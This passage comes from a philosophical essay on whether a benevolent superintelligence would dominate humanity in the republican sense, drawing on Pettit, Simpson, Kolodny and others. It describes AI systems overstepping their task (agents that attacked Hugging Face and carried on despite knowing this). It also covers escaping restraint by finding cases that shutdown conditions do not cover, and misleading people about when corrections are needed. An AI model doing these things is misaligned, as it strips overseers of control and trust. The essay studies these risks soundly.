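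Republicans have never thought that freedom includes a right to destroy others, so the galactic example is not a strong objection to them. They expect the law to prevent such destruction, and object only to an enforcer whom nobody can challenge. Humanity could also choose the terms of its restraint in advance and ask the AI to enforce them, as the man with the drinks cabinet did with his friend. But later generations would live under terms they had not chosen and might be unable to change.

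God is a poor comparison for something that people make. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument that God is good by nature, because an all-knowing being would know which action was best and a being free of irrational influences would always take it. An AI's character would depend on its training, which can go wrong, and on what its developers wanted. Nobody decides whether God exists, but a few companies and governments would decide whether to build a superintelligence, and everyone else would have to live with it. A religious person can therefore be glad that God exists and still oppose building an AI with similar powers.

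Luck claims that if a friendly AI were the right kind of agent, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. He is not confident that it would be the right kind, and he does not claim that it would deserve the trust that believers place in God.

### Whether people are free now

Simpson thinks everyone already lives at the mercy of someone else's goodwill, not just slaves and pets. If so, a benevolent superintelligence would not put most people in a new position.

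Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him, though none can do so alone. If one is hostile and two are kind, the kind ones plainly dominate the slave, because he is safe only as long as neither changes her mind. Now suppose all three are kind. The slave is safer, but still only their goodwill protects him, and by Pettit's reasoning goodwill is not enough. Ordinary people depend on their neighbours in the same way. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a man from the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Even if every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system, they could still attack him together, and only their convictions stop them.

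The state can protect him from the villagers, but something must then protect him from the state. Pettit relies on the people as a whole, who can vote, protest and, in the end, rebel. Simpson objects that if citizens who have never organised themselves already have the power to resist a government, they also have the power to crush any one person among them, and if they lack that power, the government dominates them all. He concludes that republican freedom is impossible, and that people can be free only in a sense that allows them to rely on one another's decency.

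Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of group. A town council can make new plans for whatever comes up, whereas a team of lifeguards has plans for only a few situations, such as a swimmer with cramp. He thinks the people resemble the lifeguards. A constitution gives citizens a plan for voting out a government or taking it to court, and each can expect the others to do their part, but they have no such plan for persecuting a particular neighbour. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no joint power to attack cyclists. Pettit thinks La Boétie overlooked this limit when he argued that subjects who keep a tyrant in power could simply stop.

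According to Pettit, a gang that might form is a worry only to the extent that it is likely to form, whereas a master who has power over someone already dominates that person. This distinction is convincing for a peaceful town, but less so for a place with a history of lynching, where everyone knows who would join in. Pettit accepts that hostile racists in a café dominate a customer they despise if each knows the others would back him up.

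A superintelligence would be a master in Pettit's sense, because it would be an actual agent that knew its own power and could plan for almost anything. Many copies of a weaker system might also count as a master under Frank Lovett's idea of a latent team, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a group whose members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face became a team without instructions from anyone.

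Simpson's argument makes life under a kind superintelligence look more familiar, but people would depend on the superintelligence without it depending on them. The man at the well and his neighbours all depend on one another's goodwill. A superintelligence could also be harder to restrain. Simpson discusses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but prefers to forage and meditate alone. He sets it aside because no such giants exist and because a state might be strong enough to restrain one, but a superintelligence could have the giant's power and be too strong for any state to restrain.

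### Whether an AI can be a social superior

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim against standing below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit presents this view, a difference in power creates such a ranking only if the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker one submits, for instance by feeling grateful for being left alone. The inequality also matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

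Kolodny thinks only human beings can rank above one another in this way, and calls it a kind of category mistake to regard a person as inferior to a collective body such as a state. If the same is true of AI, nobody could be inferior to a superintelligence, and his main complaint about masters would not apply to it. The complaint would still apply to anyone who ruled through the AI, just as he thinks citizens can be inferior to the officials who run a state.

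This is an odd result, because people under a superintelligence would probably behave much as inferiors do. Sparrow expects them to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. People have also bowed to gods and thanked them for mercy without thinking the gods were human. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals. An instinct that old might well respond to a machine that talked, gave orders and granted favours.

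Pettit's theory avoids the problem. He agrees that nobody can rank below a collective, but he thinks any agent with a will can dominate, whatever its rank. A mugger, for example, dominates his victim without being her social superior. A superintelligence would easily count as an agent, since Pettit requires only that a system reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them.

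Pettit also objects that Kolodny's view makes too much depend on the attitudes of the powerful. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were her only problem, he argues, it would be enough for Torvald to wish her well and regret having the power. But she would still be living by his permission. Someone who shared Kolodny's view could accept a tactful superintelligence that never used its power or took pride in it, whereas Pettit could not.

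### Power that companies already have

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising already dominate people. Companies can change what users see at will, and users have few ways to hold them to account. Users can't easily escape by closing their accounts, because email and online document services also collect data, and because voters who stay on the platforms help choose everyone's government. Before an important election in Turkey, X gave in to the government's demands to censor some content, and Turkish voters had no say in the company's decision. OpenAI cut off Victor Miller's access when he made a chatbot that would run for mayor.

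Some of Hamilton's other examples are weaker. Hamilton compares a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that ring advertisements won't spoil the surprise, to a slave who flatters his master. But Hamilton also holds that interference is unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and the advertisers aren't trying to spoil the surprise. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, think government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and no bad moods. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the algorithm and be able to challenge its decisions, since it might otherwise transmit the will of its creators.

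Hamilton concedes that newspapers and television had similar power, which fits the continuity view. The remedies fit it too, because the power belongs to companies and their executives, who are subject to the law. Users can already refuse some kinds of tracking, and the European Union has passed laws that limit how platforms use personal data. Hamilton also wants stronger international institutions, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than national legislators can respond.

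### Gaps in status and gaps in ability

Remedies like these work when the gap between the two sides is mostly one of status and law. In December 1846 British supporters paid about $700 for the freedom of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland eight years earlier. His abilities were the same afterwards, but nobody could lawfully seize him any more. Votes, courts and property rights have similarly helped wives and workers by removing a legal barrier between people who were already about equally able.

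People can have legal power over someone more capable than they are. Wealthy Romans bought educated Greeks to teach their sons, and these teachers remained slaves even when they knew far more than the family. Governments could similarly deny AI systems property, public office and weapons, which might keep very capable systems under control as long as the gap in ability was limited. But the Roman state could punish a tutor who ran away, and there might be no force strong enough to do the same to a superintelligence.

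Among humans, the most familiar large gap in ability is between parents and small children, and it closes as the children grow up. A toddler cannot resist her father, but a law against cruelty still helps her because a teacher may notice the bruises and a judge can take her away from him, and both are as capable as he is.

| Relationship | Where the gap mainly lies | Who can restrain the stronger side |
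|---|---|---|
| Slave and master | Law | Courts and legislators |
| User and platform | Money, information and law | Governments, courts and rival companies |
| Child and parent | Ability, until the child grows up | Other adults |
| Pet and owner | Ability and law | Other humans |
| Humanity and a superintelligence | Ability | Perhaps other AI systems |

If other AI systems restrained a superintelligence, people would depend on the goodwill of these guardians instead. Pettit's lifeguards suggest a partial answer. Developers might try to build guardians that could only cut off a system's electricity, and only under fixed conditions. But a superintelligence could look for a situation that those conditions didn't cover, and guardians that could handle any situation would be new masters.

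### Whether obedience would make people free

Developers could also try to build a superintelligence that would always let people correct it or shut it down. In the arrangement Rost studied, people had the right to override the system but not the practical ability. Reliable obedience would give them that ability. Whether obedience would also free them from domination depends partly on why the system obeyed.

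Pettit has argued that a moral conviction does not stop a powerful person from being a master, because he may act against it or change his mind. Simpson notes that Pettit has allowed one exception, for an inner check that makes someone unable to act, as a phobia does. A man too afraid of heights to climb a ladder cannot break in through an upstairs window, even if he wants to. By this reasoning, an AI that obeyed because it valued human control would still be a master, though a kind one, whereas an AI that could not resist correction might not be a master.

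This is awkward for developers, because an AI that understands the reasons for its values may cope better with situations nobody foresaw, as Amodei expects. Sparrow doubts whether an AI with built-in limits would be an agent, but this is less of a problem because, as Luck points out, a decent person is unable to want to torture a child for fun and is still an agent. It is less clear how developers could produce a true inability. Training has so far produced tendencies, some of them strong, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that they were exceeding their task and carried on.

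Even a perfectly obedient AI system would be under the control of the governed only if they gave the orders. If it obeyed one company or one president, everyone else would be under the power of that company or president. Pettit would want citizens to share control equally enough to pass what he calls the tough-luck test. If the state decides to build a prison near some people's homes, for example, they should have good reason to think they were merely unlucky and the decision did not depend on anyone in power being hostile or indifferent to them.

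A government that relied on an obedient superintelligence could fail this test. Suppose the system recommended the site for the prison, and voters approved it because they could find no fault with the reasons. The neighbours would have had a vote, but could not tell whether the system had treated them fairly. The system might also influence which corrections people wanted to make. Pettit counts deception as interference, so a system would still dominate people if it accepted every correction but could mislead them about when one was needed. Similarly, the man who gave his friend the key to his drinks cabinet has no real control over her if she can stop him asking for the key by telling him the cabinet is empty.
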